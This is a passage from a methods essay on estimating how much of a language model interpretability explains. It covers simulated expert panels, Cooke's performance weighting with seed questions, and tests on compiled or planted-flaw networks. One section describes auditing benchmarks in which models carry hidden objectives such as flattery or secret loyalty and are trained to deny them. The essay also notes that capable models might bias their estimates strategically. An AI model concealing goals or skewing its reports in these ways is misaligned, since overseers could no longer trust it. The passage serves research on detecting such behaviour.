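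The other obstacle is the lack of known outcomes. Researchers can check flood models against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgements without any data, and that elicitation often compensates for tests that fail to measure what people need to know. They warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgement. They also note that two risk models can give very different totals and still rank the possible remedies in the same order. Likewise, A and C might both say that researchers can explain factual recall far better than refusals. A funder could act on that ranking even if the panel never agreed on a percentage.

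### Language models as the panel

If experts are scarce, an organiser might simulate them. Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi procedure with language models. Five copies of a model each received a description of a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and gave estimates with reasons. Another copy summarised the answers without naming anyone, and the five then revised their estimates. Repeating the ransomware study this way with GPT-5.1 cost $11 and took 11 minutes.

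To test the panel's accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. They hid one AI system's success rate, showed the panel the other results, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 correlated with the real values at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the systems and benchmarks, the models did far worse, and the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks.

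These results are good, but the task was narrower than the one an organiser would set. The panel could see how similar systems had scored, and on one benchmark it made its largest error when it had to extrapolate to a hidden system that was better than all the others. No comparable scores exist for the share of a network explained. The accuracy test also used only one round, so it provides no evidence that feedback and revision improved the estimates. The models' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

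Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human panels on questions where the truth is unknown. In an earlier study by Murray's team, two groups of people had estimated the same probabilities and differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of those groups by only 5.0 points, but the gap between the two groups shows how uncertain the human standard is. The models' estimates of counts differed widely, even from each other. Asked how many criminal groups would carry out the ransomware attacks with the most capable AI, against a baseline of ten, the human experts gave a median of 30, GPT-5.1 gave 27 and Opus 4.1 gave 175. Both models had listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, so their stated reasons don't explain the difference.

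Murray and colleagues' simulated panel, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of counts and amounts were up to 70% lower. When the team combined all the steps, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The most serious objection is that the simulated experts may share their errors. Lorenz and Fritz found that, in the first round, different characters running on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same character running on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the feedback, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five characters on one model therefore give little more than one opinion, and their final agreement is almost no evidence of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead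 at the first-round spread and the disagreement between models. But different models also learn from much of the same text, so they could agree on a mistake.

Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems that supply the estimates are built in the same way as the systems being assessed. This is hard to avoid in interpretability, where a language model would be estimating how well people understand language models. Its training text may well include informal percentages that researchers and campaigners have published. If it answered 10%, an organiser could not easily tell whether it had based that figure on the evidence or copied it from its training text. More capable models might bias their answers strategically, and policymakers may distrust a simulated panel whatever its record.

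A cheaper and safer use of language models is to test draft questions. The ransom question was ambiguous, but the human panel didn't reveal this because all nine experts happened to read it as intended. The language models' answers revealed it within minutes. An organiser could run a draft of the question about model M through several language models, read the reasons for any answers that differ sharply, and correct the wording before taking up a human expert's time.

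## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Equal weights give A, B and C the same influence on the estimate for model M, although A and C each consider the other's best guess very unlikely. An organiser can't look up the share of M's behaviour that has been explained to see who is right, but she can ask all three some seed questions, whose answers she knows or soon will, and check how well their ranges match the answers. The scientists on Montserrat were weighted this way, using a rule called the classical model. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised it.

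### Calibration, informativeness and honesty

An expert is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. For example, about 90 of every 100 of her 90% ranges should contain the right answer. Organisers also score informativeness, which is how tightly an expert concentrates her probability, because an expert can be perfectly calibrated without knowing what any particular attention head does. If she knew only how much ablation effects vary across a model's heads, she could achieve this by giving the same wide range for every head.

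A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if an expert gets the best score she can expect by stating what she really believes. Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose an expert thinks that a replication has a 30% chance of success, and her penalty is the gap between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If she says 30%, she expects a penalty of

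0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

If she says 0%, she expects only 0.30, so it pays to exaggerate. Squaring the gap fixes this. Her expected penalty is then 0.21 for saying 30% and still 0.30 for saying 0%. In general, if she believes q and states p, the expected squared penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q.

A proper scoring rule for quantiles penalises errors at different rates depending on their direction. For the 5% quantile, it penalises each unit of error 19 times as heavily when the truth is below the expert's value as when it is above. If she believes there is a 5% chance that the truth is below her value, the two risks balance, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1, and moving her value either way would raise her expected penalty.

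### The calibration score

Cooke's model starts with the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the scale for each seed question into four bins. If an expert's quantiles are right, the truth falls into these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organiser counts how often it actually fell into each bin, divides by the number of questions N to get the shares s, and calculates the relative information,

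I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and grows as they diverge. Suppose A, B and C have each answered 20 seed questions. For A, the truth was below the 5% value four times, in the middle bins six and five times, and above the 95% value five times, so

I = 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) = 0.411

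and 2N·I = 40 × 0.411 = 16.4. For a calibrated expert who answers many unrelated questions, 2N·I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four counts have to add up to N). The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a value at least as large as the one observed.

| Expert | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | 2N·I | Calibration score |
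|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16.4 | 0.0009 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.38 |

Expert A's 90% ranges contained the true answer to 11 of the 20 questions. A calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 1,100 attempts. B's and C's ranges each contained the true answer to 16, which is below the expected 18 but could easily be due to chance.

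The gap between B and C means very little. If one true value just above C's 95% value had been just below it, C would have scored 0.71, higher than B. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe another case with ten seed questions. Two experts give identical ranges and differ only in four medians, all of which equal the true values for one expert. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true value equal to the median is counted in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good, and ignoring fine differences.

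### The information score and the weights

To score informativeness, the organiser compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over the whole plausible range. By default, that range runs from the lowest quantile anyone gave to the highest, plus 10% of the distance at each end. (For a seed question, it must also include the true answer.) On the question about model M, the panel's quantiles run from 2% to 60%, so the range extends to about 66% at the top and stops at 0% at the bottom. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this range that the expert's four bins cover, the information score is

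0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Expert A puts 90% of the probability between 2% and 12%, and scores 1.57. Expert B scores 0.44. Expert C scores 0.09 because C spreads the probability almost evenly between 0% and 66%.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. Global weights use the expert's average information score over the seed questions, while item weights use their information score on the question being pooled. To choose the cutoff, the organiser tries each expert's calibration score in turn, pools the experts who reach it, and scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. She keeps the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information scores.

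The table below applies several rules to the straight-line curves from the equal-weight pool.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| Calibration only | 0.1% | 60% | 40% | 22% |
| Calibration × information, range 0–66% | 0.5% | 88% | 12% | 17% |
| Calibration × information, range 0–100% | 0.3% | 75% | 25% | 19% |
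| Cutoff that only B reaches | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15% |

Every rule based on the seed questions gives A almost no weight. Multiplying by the information score doesn't change this, even though A's is by far the highest, because calibration scores vary much more. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that the best and worst calibration scores in a study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. By contrast, the information scores of the 322 experts that Hanea and Nane examined were all between 0.25 and 3.81.

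The split of the remaining weight between B and C depends on choices unrelated to either expert's knowledge. Hanea and Nane say the organiser can safely set the range for a percentage at 0–100%. In this example, doing so doubles C's weight. Using the log-odds curves instead of straight lines would lower the calibration-only median from 22% to about 20%. The seed questions give the organiser good reason to distrust A's narrow range, but not to prefer 22% to 17%.

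The cutoff can also reduce a panel to one person. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the results of 33 studies, and in 12 of them the optimised item weights all went to the best expert. Hanea and Nane reply that experts with zero weight still help to set the plausible range, and that other experts have usually contributed the same knowledge. That may be true for panels on volcanoes, but a funder who paid for a panel of developers and sceptics would probably still want to know if the published distribution came from only one of them.

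### Whether the score rewards honesty

Critics have objected that Cooke's calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. For example, suppose all 20 seed questions ask for percentages, and an expert knows nothing about the subject. She answers nine questions with 0.01%, 99.98% and 99.99%, which almost guarantees that the truth falls in the second bin, and nine more with 0.01%, 0.02% and 99.99%, which does the same for the third. On the last two, she gives one absurdly high answer and one absurdly low one. Her counts are then 1, 9, 9 and 1, which earns a perfect calibration score. Her average information score is above 4, higher than any of the 322 real experts scored, because on every question she put more than half of her probability into tiny intervals.

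Any organiser who read those answers would throw them out. A milder version would be harder to notice, in which an expert deliberately gives one bad range because she thinks too many of her other ranges contain the true answer.

Colson and Cooke describe the weights as asymptotically strictly proper, which means that with enough questions an expert does best when her stated probabilities match the frequencies she expects. This applies to frequencies over the whole set of questions, so it doesn't rule out tricks on individual ones. They also argue against giving each answer a proper score and adding up the scores. An expert who says that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, so the total can't show that she was wrong about the coin. This is a fair objection to using the total to measure calibration, but a weaker one to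 using it to set weights, because another expert who expected the run of heads would get a better total.

An organiser can report both scores. If a proper score for the quantiles also ranks A last, the case for discounting A doesn't depend on one formula.

### How often experts' ranges are right

Most experts fail the calibration test. According to Hanea and Nane, 73% of the 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. In the 49 later studies that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi collected, 133 of 516 experts (26%) scored at least 0.05. About 490 would be expected to if all 516 were calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2018) had earlier found in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. These experts were answering questions from their own fields, such as volcanic hazards, air quality and airport safety.

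The test is lenient when there are few questions. An expert whose 90% ranges miss four of ten true answers, two on each side, scores 0.10 and passes. An expert can also fail even if her ranges contain all ten true answers, because she scores only 0.02 if nine of them are below her medians. The pass rates therefore can't be used to calculate how often, on average, the experts' 90% ranges contained the true answer.

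Pooling experts' distributions removes much of the problem. Hanea and Nane examined 222 pooled distributions from 74 studies, a third of them equally weighted, and only 6.7% scored below 0.05. An organiser would get this benefit even without seed questions, because an equally weighted linear pool widens the range. Seed questions are therefore justified only if performance weights do better than equal weights.

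### Tests on questions held back from the scoring

Performance weights nearly always outperform equal weights when they are tested on the same questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke found this in 32 of the 33 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that such a comparison may not show how well the weights work for other quantities.

The usual remedy is cross-validation. With ten seed questions, the researchers set the weights using eight, score the pool on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. A pool's score is its calibration multiplied by its information. The researchers then divide the performance-weighted pool's average score by the equal-weight pool's. Colson and Cooke found that the performance-weighted pool scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, and the geometric mean of the ratios was 1.44.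 *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies. The performance-weighted pool scored higher in 42 of them, and the geometric mean was 1.63.

That advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. But in Colson and Cooke's data, the performance-weighted pools had about twice the information score of the equal-weight pools, which is roughly equivalent to halving the width of the 90% range. For someone who must choose a single plan, a range half as wide is worth a small loss of calibration. An official who mainly wants to avoid overstating what researchers understand might reasonably prefer the equal-weight pool.

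Performance weighting improved best guesses less. Cooke and his co-authors compared 570 predictions with the true values. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool, so the equal-weight pool's errors were only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's (1.65 / 1.46 = 1.13). Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from pooling whole distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200.

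### How far to trust these tests

The results varied widely between panels, which the totals don't show. Among the 33 studies, the ratio ranged from 0.44, for a panel on surgical procedures, to 7.5, for one on flight crews' mistakes. In the larger set, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. Performance weights help mainly by finding a good expert, so they help little when a panel has none. Hanea and Nane say that when everyone is poorly calibrated, equal weights seem much better than tuning the formula.

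The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Holding back three questions at a time gave 560 sets of weights. Only eight experts received weight in any set, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of it, depending on which questions were held back. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

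Earlier researchers got weaker results by holding back one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their pool gives tails a 50% chance. But if a researcher hides one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool's probability for the hidden tail falls to

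0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

Hiding a head has the opposite effect. The procedure always shifts weight away from the expert who did best on the hidden toss, so it makes performance weights look worse than they are.

Another criticism still has some force. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* notes that the measure of success, calibration multiplied by information, is the same formula that sets the weights, which may automatically favour Cooke's method. Holding back questions doesn't change that. The comparison of best guesses uses a different measure, and it showed an advantage of only about 13% over an equal-weight pool. Cooke, who devised the method, also co-wrote the comparisons of 33 and 49 studies. His data are public, and Colson and Cooke report that an earlier test on 62 studies, by Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues, also found a significant advantage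 for performance weights. But one of those colleagues, Thomas Mazzuchi, later joined Cooke for the 49-study comparison, so a test by a group with no ties to Cooke would still be useful.

The best evidence that experts differ in skill comes from a test by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, who randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its experts, question by question. An artificial expert might have one real person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce this in two or three studies. So experts who did well on some seed questions tended to do well on the others, as any method of weighting experts by performance requires.

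### Seed questions that share a surprise

The chi-square comparison assumes that the seed questions are unrelated, but they often are related because organisers take them from the same subject as the real question. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions. Such experts should score below 0.05 only 5% of the time, but they did so 25% of the time with 20 strongly related questions and 68% of the time with 100. Adding questions made the problem worse because each one was counted as new evidence when it largely repeated the others.

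If all 20 seed questions concern ablations in model M, and M compensates for lost heads much better than other models do, every expert will overestimate the damage on most of the questions. The score will then count one mistake about M as up to 20 separate mistakes.

Calleo's simplest correction replaces N with the number of unrelated questions that would carry the same information. For three real studies in the social sciences, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. If the 20 questions for A, B and C were equivalent to 12 unrelated ones, the experts' calibration scores would rise to 0.02, 0.75 and 0.61. A's score would be more than 20 times higher than before, but A's weight by calibration alone would still be only about 1.4%. The correction would matter more in a closer case. Adding questions of the same kind doesn't remove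 the need for it. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 unrelated ones.

### Seed questions for interpretability

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and timing. The best ones come from the same subject as the real question and have answers that nobody knows yet. The last resort is a question from a neighbouring subject whose answer already exists. Organisers in most fields can rarely use the best kind, because they would have to wait for a disease report or an eruption. But in interpretability, an organiser can collect the panel's answers on Monday, run the experiments on Tuesday, and have the scores that week.

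No established set of such questions turned up in the searches for published panels, so the ones below are proposals.

| Seed question | How the organiser gets the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The loss on a fixed set of texts after a named transcoder replaces one MLP layer | Run the altered model | Experts may remember figures for similar models |
| The average fall in the probability of the correct word after the ablation of a named head | Run an ablation that nobody has published | Self-repair can affect every such question in the same direction |
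| How much of the full model's performance a published circuit keeps on 500 new prompts | Repeat the study | The circuit's authors may be on the panel |
| In how many of 200 prompts from one narrow class a team with explanations beats a team without them, on a small model | Hold a short trial | It takes people's time as well as computing |

An ablation question might read, "By how many percentage points will ablating head 7 in layer 9 lower the average probability of the correct name over 500 new sentences of the Mary and John type?" An expert could answer 1, 4 and 15. If the result is 6, it falls in her third bin, between 4 and 15. She has to combine what she knows about such heads with her doubts about backup parts and unusual sentences. Hanea and Nane recommend questions that require this kind of composite judgement rather than recall.

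They also think that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the real question. That favours the last row of the table, because the question about model M is also about the percentage of prompts on which one team would beat another. Questions about loss take far fewer resources to prepare, but an expert could be very good at predicting losses and have little idea how people would use an explanation.

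An expert who thinks a share is tiny may give 0% as her 5% quantile. The true value can't be below 0%, so it can never fall in her lowest bin, however good her judgement is. Analysts usually adjust such answers by a minute amount so that the software will accept them, but this doesn't make the true value any more likely to fall in that bin. An organiser can avoid most of these cases by choosing quantities that are unlikely to be near a limit.

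The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15, provided that there are no more than 35 real questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. Given Calleo's results, an organiser should also spread the seed questions over several models, types of component and research teams. One or two specialists have to help write the questions and then can't serve on the panel, which is a real loss in such a small field. The experts should answer under supervision, because anyone with a laptop and an open model could otherwise run the ablation instead of predicting it.

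### From seed questions to a share nobody can observe

Using the weights for model M also assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real one. Cross-validation provides no direct evidence for this, because it shows only that skill carries over between questions of the same sort with known answers, put to the same people on the same occasion. Forecasting tournaments have a similar limit. Colson and Cooke cite the success of the Good Judgment Project, which selected its superforecasters by performance from more than 3,000 people, as support for performance weights. But the project selected them for predicting current events, whose outcomes eventually became known.

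Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real expertise. In an experiment by Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than its students on technical questions, in both calibration and information. However, Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that doing well at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts estimated both single quantities and how strongly pairs of quantities were related. Experts who did better at one task tended to do worse at the other.

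Estimating the share explained probably requires several skills. An expert has to predict how explanations perform in experiments, which the seed questions test fairly directly. She also has to know what researchers have published about parts of the network she has never studied, and to imagine what a month of ordinary prompts looks like. Twenty ablation questions don't test either of these. Years of work on factual recall might make C good at predicting ablations and also lead C to overestimate the total.

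In their work on language models as panellists, Lorenz and Fritz sensibly treat accuracy on similar questions with known answers as necessary but not sufficient for an estimator to be reliable. Applied to people, this standard would not justify preferring B to C, but it would justify giving little or no weight to A, since someone whose 90% ranges miss nine times out of 20 on measurable effects is unlikely to have better ranges for something harder.

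An organiser could also test part of the assumption by setting the weights using only the easily checked questions about losses and ablations, then seeing whether the weighted pool beats an equal-weight pool on the short trials with teams. Networks in which researchers have planted a known mechanism could supply more test questions. If these weights don't help even on those tests, she has no grounds for using them on model M and should publish the equal-weight median of 13% as the main result.

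## Checking the estimate against the network

Seed questions show how far to trust A, B and C, but not whether 13% is close to the true figure for model M. To check that, an organiser has to test the explanations themselves. She can try the methods that produced them on networks whose workings she already knows, measure whether the explanations help people predict what M does, or compare what separate teams have found in M.

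### Networks compiled from programs

The surest way to know what a network computes is to build it from a written program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are x's. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Researchers can compare an explanation of this network with the program step by step.

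Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own part of the activations, so there is no superposition. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a step that compresses the activations into fewer numbers. The network that counts x's went from 14 numbers per position to six with no loss of performance. Compression dropped information the task didn't require, such as which other letters were present, and made some of the remaining variables overlap.

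But compression can also change the program. One compressed network still sorted numbers with almost perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original network recorded each number's target position by switching on one of several activations, while the compressed version seems to have used the size of a single activation. The written program no longer described the network exactly, so it could no longer serve as the known correct answer. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" rather than a full validation.

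### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Another approach is to train a network to follow a chosen circuit. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) assign each step of a known program to a part of a new network. During training, they replace that part's activations on one input with its activations on another, make the same replacement in the program, and penalise the network if the two outputs differ. An earlier version of this training stopped there, so parts with no assigned step could also influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace activations in the unassigned parts and penalise any change in the output.

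The collection contains 86 small networks, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one performs a simplified version of the Mary and John task. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. They also behave more like ordinary networks than compiled ones do when researchers remove the parts that a circuit-finding method marks as irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping the activations of parts outside the known circuits, or replacing them with averages, had almost no effect, but setting them to zero did have an effect. The known circuits may therefore be slightly wrong, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

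Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks, whose true circuits are known. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison had found the two about equally good, but it scored them mostly against circuits that researchers had worked out by hand and could not be sure were right.

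That ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to tiny changes, and the gradients in these networks were unusually small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the gradients were small because the networks had been trained until they matched the circuits perfectly, which would have put some of the methods at a disadvantage.

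If the organiser already knows the circuit, she can calculate what share of it a team has found. Suppose a circuit has 20 connections, and a team reports 20, of which 16 are real. The team has found 80% of the circuit. If experts who read the team's report put the share at 95%, their estimate is 15 points too high, and the organiser could use this as a seed question.

This tests both the share of components that researchers have identified and whether the steps of an explanation match the network's own. It can't test the share of everyday behaviour explained, because each of these networks does only one thing. The networks also have too few features for a meaningful test of sparse autoencoders. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these networks won't give faithful results on the largest models, though a method that succeeds on them may still fail on the largest models.

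### Models with a hidden flaw

Auditing games, such as the one Amodei described, test whether teams can find a flaw planted in a full-sized language model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) mentions a 2025 game in which the model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the system that rates answers during training. Teams identified this objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active.

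*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a standard test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a configurable set of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target, which requires no knowledge of its internals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method, in which an auditor has the model write the user's half of a conversation, where it may be more likely to reveal a secret. A successful audit is therefore not evidence that anyone understands the network. To test explanations, an organiser should run each audit with and without access to the internals, and credit the explanations only with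 the difference in results.

The results also depend on how the trainers planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and that models better trained not to confess were harder to audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared models that showed a planted behaviour equally strongly but had learned it in different ways, using an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle's success varied substantially with the training method. But few of the differences between training methods held across behaviours, interpretability techniques and types of model.

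Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject. The differences revealed the subject of the training even on unrelated text. Across 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, an AI agent that could see these differences identified the training objective far better than agents that could only talk to the model. The traces were so strong that they masked those of ordinary chat training. A flaw that emerged from ordinary training on many kinds of data would probably leave much weaker traces.

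Researchers disagree about how to make planted flaws more realistic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which studied models trained on medical questions, advises against mixing in chat data. It recommends training on comparisons between better and worse answers rather than on examples to imitate, then moving the weights partway back towards the original model's. It also reports that its measures of realism correlate with how easy a model is to audit, but warns that they are proxies that a developer could satisfy without making the model realistic.

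For now, an organiser should plant the same flaws in several ways and report every result. If a team finds nine of ten flaws planted in one way and three planted in another, the organiser can't take either 90% or 30% as the rate for flaws that nobody planted. The audit measures only the share of planted behaviours that the team accounted for. It can't measure the share of components or of loss explained, since a team can find a flaw and leave nearly everything else in the network unexplained.

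### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Prediction has the advantage that an organiser can see who was right by running model M, without knowing M's true mechanism.

Testing predictions on the network can also settle disputes between explanations that fit the same evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of how a translation model handles gender. The model might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for both explanations, but the two make different predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

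In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on 270 small transformers. They trained the models to judge whether strings of brackets were valid, using data that fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to pair with. The string "()" passes both rules, while ")(" passes only the counting rule. The training data contained no strings like ")(", so a model could judge all of it correctly with either rule.

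Li and colleagues then tried to infer which rule each model had learned by watching its attention heads on ordinary strings. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to strings like ")(". Information about these heads improved predictions of which rule a model would apply, even after the researchers controlled for model size and training settings.

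Some of these heads, however, worked against the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removed the pattern. Models whose heads always attended most to the offending positions became worse at applying the nesting rule, but models with a second type of head, whose target depended on how the string ended, became better at it. In another experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions, and removing the heads that predicted their behaviour had almost no effect. Someone could therefore forecast a model's behaviour correctly and have the mechanism backwards. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where red hair can predict how a person responds to painkillers without causing the response.

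They don't regard this as a failure, because their aim was to predict what the models do. But it means a good forecast isn't evidence for a particular account of the steps a model takes. Their method also requires a large population of models, in which researchers can see that a pattern and a rule tend to occur together. An organiser with only model M doesn't have one.

Tests on ordinary inputs can also miss part of what a model has learned. Some one-layer models in the study applied a third rule, based only on the first bracket, to strings like ")(". They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, or they would have got many of them wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models suppress it on familiar data. Similarly, spreading the heads' attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and the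 size of this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unusual strings. An explanation could account for every answer in M's September log and still be wrong about what M does with requests outside it.

### Using a mechanism to predict mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would give a wrong answer after changes to the prompt that should not have mattered. They based these predictions on mechanisms that earlier experiments had tested by intervention. In the Mary and John task, for instance, the model has to work out the position of the name it should give. To check a new prompt, they copied the activations that carry this position from that prompt into several prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the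 mechanism implies, the model had probably worked out the position correctly on the new prompt too.

They compared this check with other methods, including the model's own confidence in its answers. Each method is scored by its AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Mechanism check |
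|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John task, names from another language | 98% and 83% | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is in a range, different currency | 96% and 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 90% and 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, added distraction | 65% and 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 97% and 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

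The mechanism check was the best method in eight of the ten changed tasks, five of which appear here. It had the biggest advantage where researchers knew the mechanism well. The multiple-choice questions range from international law to abstract algebra and have little in common except their format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them. Without the added distraction, the check did slightly worse on these questions than the model's confidence did. One would expect this pattern if fuller explanations give better predictions, but five tasks are too few to establish that they do.

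Activations that pass an intervention test don't always predict the model's mistakes well. In general, the more reliably intervening on the located activations changed the model's answers as the mechanism implied, the better those activations predicted mistakes. But this relationship disappeared once the interventions worked almost perfectly. Some activations in early layers had strong effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model easily computes the variables they represent whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

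### A competition on mathematical reasoning

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes the largest planned test of this sort, a 2026 competition for detecting brittle reasoning. Each entry would receive a hard mathematical problem and a model that has solved it, and would have to predict whether the model would still succeed after changes to the problem, such as different side lengths for a triangle. Mathematicians have written the solutions as short programs, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they like. Thirty unpublished problems and at least eight models give about 240 test cases.

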